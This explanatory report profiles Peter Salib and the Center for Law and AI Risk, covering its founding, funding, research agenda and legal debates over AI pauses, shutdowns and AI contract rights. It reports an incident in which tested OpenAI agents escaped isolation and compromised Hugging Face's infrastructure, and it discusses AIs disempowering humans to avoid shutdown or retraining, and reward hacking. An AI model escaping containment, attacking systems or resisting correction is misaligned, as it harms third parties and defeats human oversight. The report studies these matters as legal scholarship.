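# Peter Salib and the Center for Law and AI Risk

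## What is the Center for Law and AI Risk, and what part did Peter Salib play in starting it?

The Center for Law and AI Risk, or CLAIR, is a small American network of law professors that supports legal scholarship on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It became public in March 2024. Peter Salib of the University of Houston and Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama each hold the title of founder and co-director, and a third law professor, Kevin Frazier, has also used the title of co-director. (A Danish research group with the same acronym, which presents itself in the Center for Law, AI & Robotics' *The Future of Law in a World of Intelligent Systems*, has nothing to do with it.)

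Salib earned a law degree at the University of Chicago, clerked for the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook and practised at the law firm Sidley Austin. He then held a Climenko Fellowship at Harvard Law School, a post for lawyers moving into teaching. He is now a tenured associate professor with an endowed chair at the University of Houston Law Center, according to its faculty page *Peter N. Salib*.

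Salib's early papers had little to do with AI risk. They treated machine learning as a tool for running the law better. One proposed simulating juries so that courts could certify class actions they would otherwise have to turn away. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Salib attributed his interest in AI risk to watching language models improve, reading books such as *Superintelligence*, and having long conversations with the philosopher Simon Goldstein. When he was looking for his first academic job, nobody could apply as a scholar of law and AI. A candidate had to be, say, a civil procedure scholar who had a paper on machine learning. Colleagues asked whether AI risk wasn't a bit like science fiction, and Salib waited until his tenure file was mostly complete before going "all in" on the subject.

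Arbel came from private law, mainly contracts and defamation, and holds a Harvard doctorate. He is the William Alfred Rose Professor at Alabama, where he also directs the law school's AI Legal Studies Initiative, which is separate from the center.

### Terms and neighbours

Arbel, Salib and six other scholars announced the center in *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024), an article on the legal news site Lawfare that also sets out most of the center's vocabulary. They use "AI safety" to mean studying and reducing the risks that powerful AI systems pose to human life, bodily integrity, individual autonomy and the environment. Harm can occur because people misuse a system, because the system fails, or because it acts on its own toward a goal nobody intended. The last possibility gives rise to the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue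 what its makers or users want.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a whole society. The article's examples include AI-enabled bioterrorism, cyberattacks and totalitarian rule. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The authors use "AI safety law" to mean a field of legal scholarship on how rules and institutions could reduce such harm. The field was still mostly a proposal when they wrote, so the center mainly does what people in AI safety call field-building, which means recruiting, funding and connecting researchers until a subject can sustain itself in universities.

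The center is easy to confuse with two other organisations. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that hosted the workshop from which the network grew. Salib is its law and policy advisor. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a think tank that advises policymakers and does longer-range legal research, with hubs in Washington and in Cambridge, England, according to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. It has several teams of legal experts around the world. The center's leaders all have ties to the institute. Salib and Arbel hold fellowships there, and Frazier has been an affiliate.

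### Why a law review mattered

The founders' first project is hard to understand without knowing how American law professors publish. These professors publish mainly in law reviews, which law students run. Students choose and edit the articles and check the footnotes, which can number in the hundreds. This is true even at the most prestigious journals, the *Harvard Law Review* and the *Yale Law Journal*. Salib told Filan that at Harvard, perhaps sixty student editors debate the final candidates and vote on them together.

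Filan, who comes from machine learning, found this hard to believe. Salib is "weakly in favor" of the system, though he granted that students don't know the literature and so can't easily tell what is original. In a peer-reviewed discipline, a scholar writes for the few specialists likely to referee the paper, and if an idea is out of fashion, every available referee may already be against it. A law review has several dozen bright generalists as editors, and they have less of a stake in the old questions. Law also has many more journals, so an author can be happy to publish in any of the top 20, or even the top 50.

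This helps anyone trying to establish a new subject, because the people they have to persuade are students in their twenties, and acceptance by the right group of them carries weight with the whole profession. Salib had expected *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the paper he wrote with Goldstein, to go unpublished or to end up in a more or less random journal. The *Virginia Law Review* accepted it, and Salib took that as a sign that law students were open to these questions.

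For a symposium, a journal sets aside space for a group of papers on one theme, and the authors usually meet to present them. A symposium is a stronger sign than a single article in a leading review that the journal's editors think the theme itself deserves attention.

### From workshop to center

In August 2023, more than 20 people met at the Center for AI Safety's offices in San Francisco to ask what law could do about society-wide risks from AI. Arbel and colleagues describe a mix of legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists, with the lawyers coming from fields as different as contracts and constitutional law. The meeting produced a set of shared propositions and a first list of research questions.

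In June 2025, Salib told Filan that he had begun doing "a little bit of advising work" for the Center for AI Safety, and that as part of it he helped organise a summit for law professors interested in existential risk "two or three summers ago". Given the timing, this was almost certainly the August 2023 meeting. Salib said he came to know Arbel and Frazier through it.

The three of them formed what they called a consortium and sought funding for a symposium on AI safety at a top law review. Their request is still on Manifund, a charitable funding platform where chosen individuals, known as regrantors, direct money from a shared pool. The regrantor for this request was Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The consortium would put out a call for papers and bring the selected authors together in person, and the grant would pay for their flights and hotels. They also argued that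 student editors would be more likely to agree to the event if someone else was paying for it.

Hendrycks gave several reasons for backing it. Legal academics were very interested in AI, a symposium at a leading journal would greatly raise AI safety's standing among them, and the consortium's members understood their profession's customs well enough to succeed. Hendrycks thought the surge of interest made this the best time to approach top law reviews, but acceptance was "not guaranteed". If none accepted, the three could spend the money on something else, such as a prize competition, provided it helped reduce existential risk by making AI safety more prominent in law.

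Hendrycks declared no conflict of interest in making this endorsement, but ran the organisation that had hosted the workshop and that Salib was already advising.

The project never received the money. Rachel Weinberg of Manifund wrote that an unexpected rush of year-end grants had drained the shared pool, leaving too little for the last few projects, including this one. The refusal therefore dates to around the turn of 2024 and was not a judgment on the idea. Weinberg addressed the reply to "Peter", which suggests that Salib was handling the application.

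The request does not use the name Center for Law and AI Risk, but the consortium's three members later appear as the center's directors, so it is reasonable to see the consortium as the center before it had a name. The name appeared in the workshop's research agenda, which Lawfare published on 11 March 2024 under eight authors' names. The agenda's introduction referred readers to the "newly formed" center, where scholars could workshop papers and exchange ideas, and to the Center for AI Safety, which was interested in providing computing power and other technical support to legal scholars. Salib was the contact for that support. The agenda did not name a founder or director of the Center for Law and AI Risk.

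### Money

Two figures for the center's funding are public. On a July 2025 CV, Arbel (2025) reports raising $500,000 in philanthropic contributions for the center, without naming the donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $134,000 for general support of the center, with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the source.

In 2024 the fund had twelve evaluators in three groups, and each evaluator estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant organisation. Software combined the estimates, and Tallinn could then adjust the result. For the center, the main group of evaluators recommended $62,000, a group concerned with freedom recommended $52,000, and a group concerned with fairness recommended nothing. The last $20,000 came from a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's views. Recommendations across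 the whole round totalled about $19 million, so the center's share was under one percent, and less than an eighth of the Center for AI Safety's.

It is unclear whether the center received the recommended grant, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons. The fund's table has a column for the charity that will receive each grant, because many small projects have no charitable status of their own and take gifts through a sponsor. Other rows name a charity or a university, but the center's row has only the word "Pledged". The entry is the same in the fund's cumulative list, which has since been extended to 2026. That list has no entry for the center in the 2025 or 2026 rounds, and the center may have applied unsuccessfully or not applied at all.

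Arbel wrote the CV after the 2024 round had closed, so the $500,000 may well include Tallinn's $134,000, and adding the two figures could count his money twice. Other donors gave about $366,000 if the figures overlap and the full $500,000 if they don't, so most of the money Arbel reports came from donors not named in the CV. Half a million dollars would cover a lot of travel and lodging, but it would not pay a full-time research staff for long.

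### Who founded it

Houston's faculty page lists Salib as "Founder and Executive Co-Director", and the University of Alabama School of Law's *Yonathan Arbel* describes Arbel as "a co-director and founder". These descriptions don't conflict, because neither university claims that its professor founded the center alone. The word "Executive" also appears in *Peter Salib*, a biography from Forethought, a research organisation where Salib was a visiting scholar, while LawAI's *Prof Peter N. Salib* has only "co-director". "Executive" might mean that Salib handles the day-to-day running, or it might equally be a courtesy title. No public document explains the difference.

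It is unclear whether Frazier is still a director. He listed himself as co-director on a CV, Frazier (2025), and had the same title on a podcast, Lawfare's *Kevin Frazier on Prioritizing AI Research*. In June 2025 Salib still said that Arbel and Frazier "help run CLAIR" with him. Frazier has since moved from St. Thomas University in Florida to the University of Texas. He doesn't use the word "founder" on his CV, although he was in the consortium from the start.

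The evidence that Salib was a founder goes beyond his job title. He was advising the Center for AI Safety before the network existed, he helped to organise the meeting at which its future directors came together, and he seems to have been the contact for its first known funding request. Without his link to San Francisco, the three would probably not have met when they did. Arbel has about as strong a claim to be a founder. His CV contains the only public statement about raising money for the center, and it also lists him as the founder of an "AI Legal Safety Initiative" in 2023. The Lawfare article uses nearly the same name, "The Legal AI Safety Initiative", for the August workshop, so Arbel may be claiming to have founded the workshop group, but the entry could also refer to the programme at Alabama. It is safest to call each man a co-founder.

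There is no record of how they have divided the work since then. The directors' biographies mention no employees or board, and they don't specify whether the center is a registered nonprofit, a project of another charity, or just a name that a few professors use.

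## Why do its founders want law professors to work on catastrophic AI risk?

In the 2024 Lawfare article that announced the center, Arbel and colleagues argued that making AI safe is partly a job for the law and that legal scholars have a contribution of their own to make. They expected some colleagues to feel unqualified because AI questions can look like engineering questions, but wrote that lawyers of all kinds could contribute without a technical background. At its launch, the center promised little more than a place to workshop papers and "a community to exchange ideas".

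Their case starts from three propositions that came out of the 2023 workshop. The first is that AI will have significant effects throughout society, though the participants disagreed about their size and timing. The second is that AI could do large-scale harm to human life, limb and freedom, and that this danger will probably grow as systems become more capable and more independent, unless regulation limits it. The third is that lawyers have an important role in reducing the danger.

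The argument depends mostly on the third proposition, because a reader could accept the first two and still think the work belongs to computer scientists. The authors point out that lawyers are used to dealing with private incentives and with collective action problems, in which everyone acts sensibly but the result is bad for all. Lawyers also write rules for complex systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, and they know how to regulate both before harm occurs, with licences and inspections, and afterwards, with lawsuits and fines.

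The article's list of what makes AI dangerous supports the argument more than the authors acknowledge. It includes market pressure, rivalry between countries, weak oversight, and the way AI companies govern themselves. These have little to do with software, so a better training method would not remove a company's reason to cut corners.

There is also some evidence that people worried about AI were neglecting the law. AEI's *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* reports that a search of two main online forums of the AI safety community found no mention of the court cases most relevant to a pause in AI development. Yet the constitutional problem is serious. Lower courts have treated software as a kind of speech, and John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution sees a good, though untested, argument that the First Amendment protects a company's right to train a large model on lawfully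 gathered data.

### Alignment as a principal-agent problem

The Lawfare article's boldest claim is that the alignment problem is "another iteration of the principal-agent problem", which lawyers know well. A principal gets another person, the agent, to act for them, as shareholders do with managers and clients do with lawyers.

The agent has their own interests and knows things the principal doesn't, such as how hard they are working. A contract can't fully fix this, because nobody can write down in advance what the agent should do in every situation. So an agent can follow the wording of the contract and still serve the principal badly. For example, if a bank pays its managers for each new account, some of them will open accounts that no customer wanted.

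Law has several remedies. Audits and disclosure rules reduce the gap in knowledge between principal and agent. Fiduciary duties require the agent to act loyally in the principal's interest, even in situations the contract doesn't cover. The threat of damages or dismissal deters misconduct.

An AI developer is in a similar position. It can't specify everything it wants, so it trains the system on rewards that stand in for its goals. The system may then learn to score well without doing the intended task, as the bank manager did. Researchers call this reward hacking. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield developed the comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), where they pointed out that contracts between people work because courts and shared customs fill the gaps. An AI system would need something similar.

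The analogy describes the problem well but is less useful for finding remedies. Damages deter people who have money to lose, and prison deters people who value their freedom. An AI system today can't own anything or be a defendant, and nobody can reliably tell what it would mind losing. AI systems are also hard to inspect, and one of the agenda's questions is how to audit systems that may be "inscrutable and, under certain assumptions, deceitful". But a developer can retrain a model or run the same test on it thousands of times, which no employer can do with an employee.

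*The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026) gives reasons to doubt that AI agents are easy to dismiss, even though a computer can be switched off. An employer has to identify an agent before dismissing it. In July 2026, during an internal security test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another set up their own message board and broke out onto the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

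Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. For informational, economic and societal harms, the main thing missing was legal authority or an institution to use it. For physical harms and for agentic systems, which act on their own, it was the technical ability to stop them.

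That is awkward for the center's founders, because many catastrophic scenarios involve agentic systems. Lawyers can still help, since a statute can require companies to build the missing ability if the engineering is possible. Perez proposes a duty of this kind.

### The range of the agenda

The Lawfare agenda has 64 numbered entries. Ten are background questions, such as whether to regulate the engineer, the company or the system. The rest come under eleven headings, from international law to corporate law and financial regulation. Constitutional and administrative law has the most entries, with nine, and environmental law has two.

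Many of the questions are about how an old legal doctrine applies when AI is involved. When do an AI system's actions on another country's territory count as an act of war? Does limited liability, the rule that shareholders aren't personally responsible for a company's debts, make the release of dangerous systems more likely? Could taxes set a desirable pace of AI development?

The authors called the list preliminary and warned that it reflected a small group at a single meeting. It doesn't rank the questions, so a newcomer can't tell which ones matter most for catastrophic risk. Later essays answer some of them at greater length. One question was when to regulate, given that nobody knows how fast AI will progress. *Radical Optionality* proposes building capable regulators now, with flexible powers and good information, while placing negligible burdens on AI companies. Taxpayers would bear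 most of the cost. Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), which addresses incentives, recommends that governments reward safety at a time when they are passing few rules.

### Would an agreement to pause break antitrust law?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. An AI company may slow down on its own, but agreeing with its rivals to slow down is legally dangerous, because a pause limits what customers can buy, much as a cartel does.

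Good motives may not protect an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and told the engineers, in effect, to take that argument to Congress.

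The question was hypothetical when the eight scholars raised it in 2024. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than the companies would under competition makes their subscriptions worth less.

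The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their case therefore depends on whether a set of public statements amounted to an agreement, and courts normally require more than similar behavior by rivals to find one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed the company to Amodei's plan for embedded outside evaluators. That sounds more like a promise, but letting in an evaluator doesn't by itself hold back a product.

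Another question in the agenda was how the law could encourage safe coordination. Amodei wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, according to Huamani.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments can, without action by Congress, allow companies to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. The usual legal basis is state-action immunity, which protects private conduct that a state has clearly adopted as its policy and actively supervises. State approval without supervision would probably not be enough.

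Even a lawful pause might not last. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) repeats an earlier argument that a moratorium needs every government and every firm to comply, while each has a strong incentive to defect. US antitrust reform can't solve that problem, though it would remove one excuse for not pausing.

### Would an emergency shutdown be a taking?

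The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The government nearly always has to pay if it takes property for itself, but if it only restricts what owners may do, courts usually decide by weighing the owner's loss, investors' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Switching off a model looks more like a restriction, since the government doesn't acquire it.

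The length of a shutdown also matters. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The government would therefore probably owe nothing for a short emergency shutdown. A permanent ban that left a model worthless would give its owner a much better claim, although the government could reply that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public.

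Something close to an emergency shutdown happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. Perez reports that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. He adds that Congress has never decided who may order an AI system to halt, which leaves a more basic issue unsettled than the agenda's question about the downsides of such a power.

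Salib and Arbel gave their own answer in *Instead of Nationalizing AI, Give the Government a Pause Button*, an essay published in the online magazine AI Frontiers in autumn 2026. They argue that nationalising AI would do more harm than good, and that narrower powers, such as taxation and a right to pause AI, can deal with problems from inequality to catastrophic risk.

The essay's keywords also include Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed making AI companies hand over half their stock. The Cato Institute (2026) cites the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who thinks this would probably violate the Takings Clause even if Congress called it a tax. A pause power is less likely to violate the clause, because the shareholders keep their shares and the company keeps its model.

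A federal power to halt AI models would probably still need an act of Congress. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), no federal agency has the authority to license AI models, and an agency can't simply claim it, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect Congress to speak clearly on matters of great importance. The same reasoning seems to apply to halting them.

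Some people who share the founders' worries don't want a pause. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even someone concerned only with catastrophe should oppose one, because the most likely versions would set safety back. Leicht's argument covers more than emergency powers, but the concern about implementation applies to them too. In June the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Without such a process, a power to pause AI could be used to punish companies the government dislikes.

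### Should AI agents be able to make contracts?

Two questions on the agenda are how far AI agents should be legally able to make contracts or form corporations, and how this would affect the risk they pose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that sufficiently capable agents should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Corporations, which aren't human either, already have these rights. Giving them to AI agents is meant to protect people, and the argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

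Salib and Goldstein imagine AI systems that can carry out long-term plans and whose goals conflict with human goals. With no legal relations between the two sides, each has reason to fear the other. Humans might switch the AI off or retrain it, and the AI might disempower humans first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

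They argue that a right not to be harmed would change little. Contracts would change more, because they let humans and AIs trade repeatedly, and war would destroy the gains from future trade. Suppose that trade is worth *g* to the AI each year, and that it values each year's gain at a fraction *δ* of the previous year's. Trading indefinitely is then worth *g*/(1 − *δ*), which is 20*g* if *δ* is 0.95. Peace is the better choice for the AI as long as this exceeds what it could gain by attacking, and the same calculation applies to humans.

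The proposal's weak point is that an AI would gain more from attacking than from trading with humans if it could seize everything with few losses, or if it no longer had any use for human goods and labour. Contract rights also require courts that can enforce judgments against both the AI and the humans who cheat it. The proposal is therefore most convincing while AI systems are powerful enough to be dangerous but still benefit from dealing with us.

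Salib calls the wider idea "law as an alignment technology". According to Salib's biography at Forethought, corporations and states are powerful and often have bad aims, but the rule of law gives them reasons to behave. Salib wants to use legal rights and duties to give powerful AI systems similar reasons. Most technical work on alignment tries to change a system's goals, whereas Salib's approach would make good behaviour advantageous even for a system with the wrong goals. It also addresses the gap in the principal-agent analogy, because an AI that owns property has something a court can take away.

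Other legal scholars use law to help define good behaviour for AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) is about designing these systems to follow appropriate legal rules and methods. This raises the problem of whether a machine can break a law that doesn't apply to it. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* contrasts two answers. One is to treat "that AI violated the Sherman Act" as shorthand for "a human who did the same would have violated it". The other is to give AI agents real legal duties, which the essay argues for in some cases.

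There is no sign that the center endorses Salib's view. The Lawfare agenda presents AI contracting as an open question, and someone who thinks AI rights are a terrible idea could still join the network. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, an essay in AI Frontiers, reports that several US states have moved to ban legal status for AI. Since contract law is mostly state law, such bans could rule out Salib and Goldstein's remedy before anyone has tried it.

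### Objections to the field

Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024) that society can address both catastrophic risk and the harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination in hiring or wrongful arrests. They are answering a common complaint that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. They favour regulating AI systems themselves as well as their separate uses, and the same oversight can address both kinds of harm. An audit of a general-purpose model, for instance, could check whether it is biased and whether it would help with making bioweapons.

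This answer is good on regulation but weaker on scholarship, because a professor who spends a year on existential risk doesn't spend it on hiring discrimination. The Lawfare agenda does cover surveillance, manipulation and the fair distribution of AI's benefits, but none of its 64 entries mentions discrimination. Arbel's own programme at Alabama is broader. University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Legal Studies* defines AI safety as ensuring that future systems are deployed in a "safe, responsible, and equitable manner".

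AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* makes a more political objection. It argues that doomsday predictions and utopian visions both treat the public as passive witnesses to something inevitable, when the real fight is over who holds power. The founders could point out that the agenda does address power, through its questions on market concentration, self-regulation and regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. But those questions are for experts to answer, and the institute wants a popular movement.

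In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that treating AI's harms as "risks" is a choice that brings with it the limitations of risk regulation. Regulators tend to try to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom ask whether people should use it at all. They handle measurable harms better than injuries to dignity or rights, can pass off political decisions as technical ones, and don't usually compensate the injured.

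The agenda partly addresses this criticism. It includes the question of whether some developments are dangerous enough to ban outright, as well as several questions about tort law, which does compensate victims. But Kaminski's point about measurement is, if anything, more troubling for catastrophic risk. Regulators have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds of a future one, so their figures would rest heavily on judgment while looking like measurements.

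The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it with familiar methods. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, and they warn that tightly restricting who may have powerful models would concentrate power.

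If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much of the founders' programme would still make sense, because contract, tort and antitrust law are the familiar means the two have in mind. The workshop's first proposition also did not specify a timeline. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers*, Salib accepts that language models do not fit the older picture of an AI that pursues some arbitrary goal until it destroys the world, but argues that they are risky in other ways.

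The disagreement matters most to the case for special emergency powers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. That a leading company failed to contain its own agents counts against the idea that ordinary precautions will keep such systems contained. But Hugging Face's own security, an ordinary defence, ended the attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite that as an example of resilience.

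## What has the center organised, and has it changed what law schools do?

The center's only known activities are offering to workshop papers, starting a research network with a mailing list, and announcing one writers' retreat. It may also have hosted a roundtable in Alabama and a talk at Harvard, but no source names it as host of either. Several leading law schools now teach courses that touch on catastrophic AI risk, but nothing on the public record shows that the center was responsible for any of them.

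### Events and programmes

When the center opened in March 2024, Arbel and colleagues wrote that scholars would be able to workshop papers there. In a legal workshop, an author circulates a draft for other scholars to criticize, usually before sending it to law reviews. Colleagues can catch an unoriginal argument that a law review's student editors would miss. The eight authors also planned to meet regularly, take in new members and periodically update their research questions. There is no public record of a paper workshop under the center's name that year, and the list of questions on Lawfare still has its original date.

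Another possible center event is an "Inaugural Roundtable AI Safety" at Alabama's law school, which Arbel lists among his 2025 presentations without naming an organiser. It could equally have been run by Arbel's AI Legal Studies Initiative at the same school. The school describes AI safety as the initiative's focus and invites students and scholars to its "public symposia".

The roundtable may not have happened yet when Arbel listed it. His CV is dated 3 July 2025, but the same list includes a workshop that took place in August 2025 and a talk at Stanford in 2026, so some entries were still in the future. The word "inaugural" suggests that Arbel or his colleagues expected to hold more. No participant list, paper or second roundtable has been found.

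Salib and Arbel also spoke at a lunchtime event at Harvard Law School on 22 September 2025. Harvard Law School's *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025) describes a one-hour introduction to catastrophic risk for people with no technical background. The two professors would cover the debate over when transformative AI might arrive, what it could do to society and how regulators might respond. They set aside plenty of time for questions, including some about careers.

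The center's name is not in the listing, which identifies the speakers by their old Harvard posts and degrees. Harvard Law School's calendar entry lists a student in the class of 2027 as the organiser and no sponsor. Most likely the student invited two people with Harvard connections to talk about their subject. On this evidence it was not a center event, though it still helped build the field by introducing students to the idea of a career in AI safety law.

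In October 2025 the center announced a research network and a mailing list. Both suit an organisation that has no known staff and whose members teach at different universities. Outsiders can check very little about either, because the number of subscribers and the names of the network's members aren't public.

The center's most concrete offer was a four-day writers' retreat in Texas, announced for 20–23 February 2026. Participants would get lodging, meals and a $1,000 honorarium. A retreat doesn't need the agreement of a board of student editors, which was the main difficulty with the founders' first project, the law review symposium. It is also fairly cheap, since honoraria for twenty writers would total $20,000, a small part of the half million dollars Arbel reports raising.

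It is unclear whether the retreat took place. No account of it, list of participants or paper written there seems to be public. In September 2026, Salib's faculty page at the University of Houston Law Center still gave his title at the center but listed none of its activities. The lack of public information is weak evidence that the retreat did not happen, since a dozen professors could hold a long weekend of writing in Texas without publicising it. Articles written there would be better evidence, but a draft from February 2026 might not appear in print until 2027.

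No later event under the center's name has turned up either. Salib and Arbel wrote their autumn 2026 essay on a pause power as individual authors, though their biographies mention the center.

The symposium apparently never happened. The directors may have found other funding after the Manifund request *Funding a consortium of legal scholars and academics doing AI safety* failed, but there is no sign that a law review agreed to host the event.

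The center also has no publicly advertised fellowship or student programme. A student who wants one would do better to look at LawAI, which runs research fellowships and expenses-paid events. Its *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026* offered about 90 American lawyers, students and academics four days in Warrenton, Virginia, with flights, rooms and meals covered. Participants could present their own work in short talks.

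### Who took part, and what did they write?

The only people known to have taken part in the center's work are its directors and, more loosely, their co-authors on the 2024 agenda. Several of them have kept writing about AI risk. Arbel lists an article with Mirit Eyal on tax policy for AI safety, forthcoming in the *SMU Law Review*, which takes up one of the agenda's tax questions. He also lists two unfinished papers, "Governing AGI" with Salib and "Governing X-Risk" with Matthew Tokson, who helped write the agenda. Salib has a book on AI rights forthcoming from Cambridge University Press, according to the University of Houston Law Center.

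These publications are poor evidence of the center's influence, because their authors were interested in the subject before the center existed. Salib had been waiting for tenure to write about AI risk full time, and Arbel and Tokson were already working together on AI regulation. Field-building succeeds when it recruits people who would otherwise have written about something else, and no scholar has publicly said that the center did this for them.

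Law reviews offer one way to look for such people. By custom, the first footnote of an article thanks the colleagues who read the draft and the workshops where the author presented it. If the center has workshopped many papers, its name should appear in those footnotes. Nobody seems to have published a count. Even a large count would need careful interpretation, because authors thank people generously, and someone thanked for comments may not be the reason the paper exists.

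*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists 18 institutional affiliations, including LawAI and Hebrew University, where Noam Kolt of the original eight teaches, but not the center. This doesn't rule out informal help, and most professors would list their university rather than a network they belong to.

### The same people meet elsewhere

The center's directors also meet other scholars at events the center doesn't run, so credit would be hard to assign even with better records. The best documented of these events is a workshop on "law-following AI" at the University of Cambridge on 6–8 August 2025, which more than forty scholars attended. LawAI hosted it, with support from a Cambridge research centre and a British government research agency, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Salib, Arbel and Frazier are among the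 proceedings' 32 authors.

A law-following AI is an agent that refuses illegal orders and refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The idea responds to a gap in ordinary alignment, since an agent that reliably did what its user intended would commit fraud if the user intended it. Developers could give the agent moral values that the user can't override, but people disagree about morality. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law has a better claim to constrain the agent, because elected legislatures make it, people can look it up, and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

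The workshop participants disagreed about how much private companies need this. Some thought that existing rules, such as an employer's liability for what employees do, could be adapted to AI agents and would give companies enough reason to be careful. Others pointed out that companies carry insurance, so liability makes them safer only if insurers can price the risk correctly or push their customers to reduce it. Insurers don't seem to have managed this in cybersecurity.

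The case is stronger for governments. Officials often have immunity from lawsuits, and a president can pardon those who commit crimes. Conscience or the fear of prison often stops human officials from breaking the law, but an AI agent would by default have neither. Few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

The idea itself also raised worries. People tend to resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and an agent that never broke any rule might enforce some that legislators never expected anyone to apply strictly. Someone would have to decide whether the agent should read a statute by its wording or by its purpose.

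Law-following AI is close to Salib's own subject, but his proposal relies on an AI system's incentives, whereas a law-following system would refuse to break the law because its developers designed it that way. The Cambridge event was an obvious place for scholars to compare the two approaches, and scholars who wrote a paper after such a conversation could reasonably credit LawAI, Salib, the center or none of them. LawAI has since made the event a series, with a second meeting, the *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026*.

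Emory University's law school runs another regular meeting, a roundtable on AI that Matthew Sag and Charlotte Tschider founded in early 2022, about two years before the center's launch. Sag's *Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* lists Salib and Arbel among the past participants. The organisers plan a sixth meeting for spring 2027.

The roundtable covers AI law in general. Its prizes for the best papers of 2022 to 2025 went to work on human oversight of automated decisions, self-driving cars, using AI to recreate the dead, and federalism. *2026 Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* (Sag, 2026) lists a session paper on strict liability for frontier AI, which would make a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, alongside others on deepfakes and web scraping. The 2024 agenda had included the question of how liability could limit large-scale risks.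 Arbel attended in 2024, as did Chinmayi Sharma, another of the eight authors. So a mainstream meeting has taken up liability for large-scale AI risks, and people connected with the center have attended it. But they had other reasons to be there, and the organisers had been holding the meeting for years without the center's help.

The directors' ties to LawAI make it even harder to tell which changes are due to the center. Frazier was once a senior research fellow at LawAI, according to Texas Law's *Contact the AI Innovation and Law Program*. If he persuades a colleague to write about catastrophic risk, it would take some effort to determine which of his affiliations should get the credit.

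### What law schools now teach

The Harvard course that bears most directly on catastrophic risk is Legal Architecture for AI National Security Contingencies. Lawrence Lessig, best known for his work on internet law, and Jack Goldsmith, a former senior Justice Department lawyer, taught it in fall 2025, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *‘We don’t know what the risks are’* (2026). Lessig was worried that people might lose control of AI or deploy it catastrophically, so he created the course with Goldsmith, according to the Harvard Law Bulletin's *‘We don’t know what the risks are’* (2026). It covered cybersecurity, surveillance and the government's powers in a crisis, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, helped teach it.

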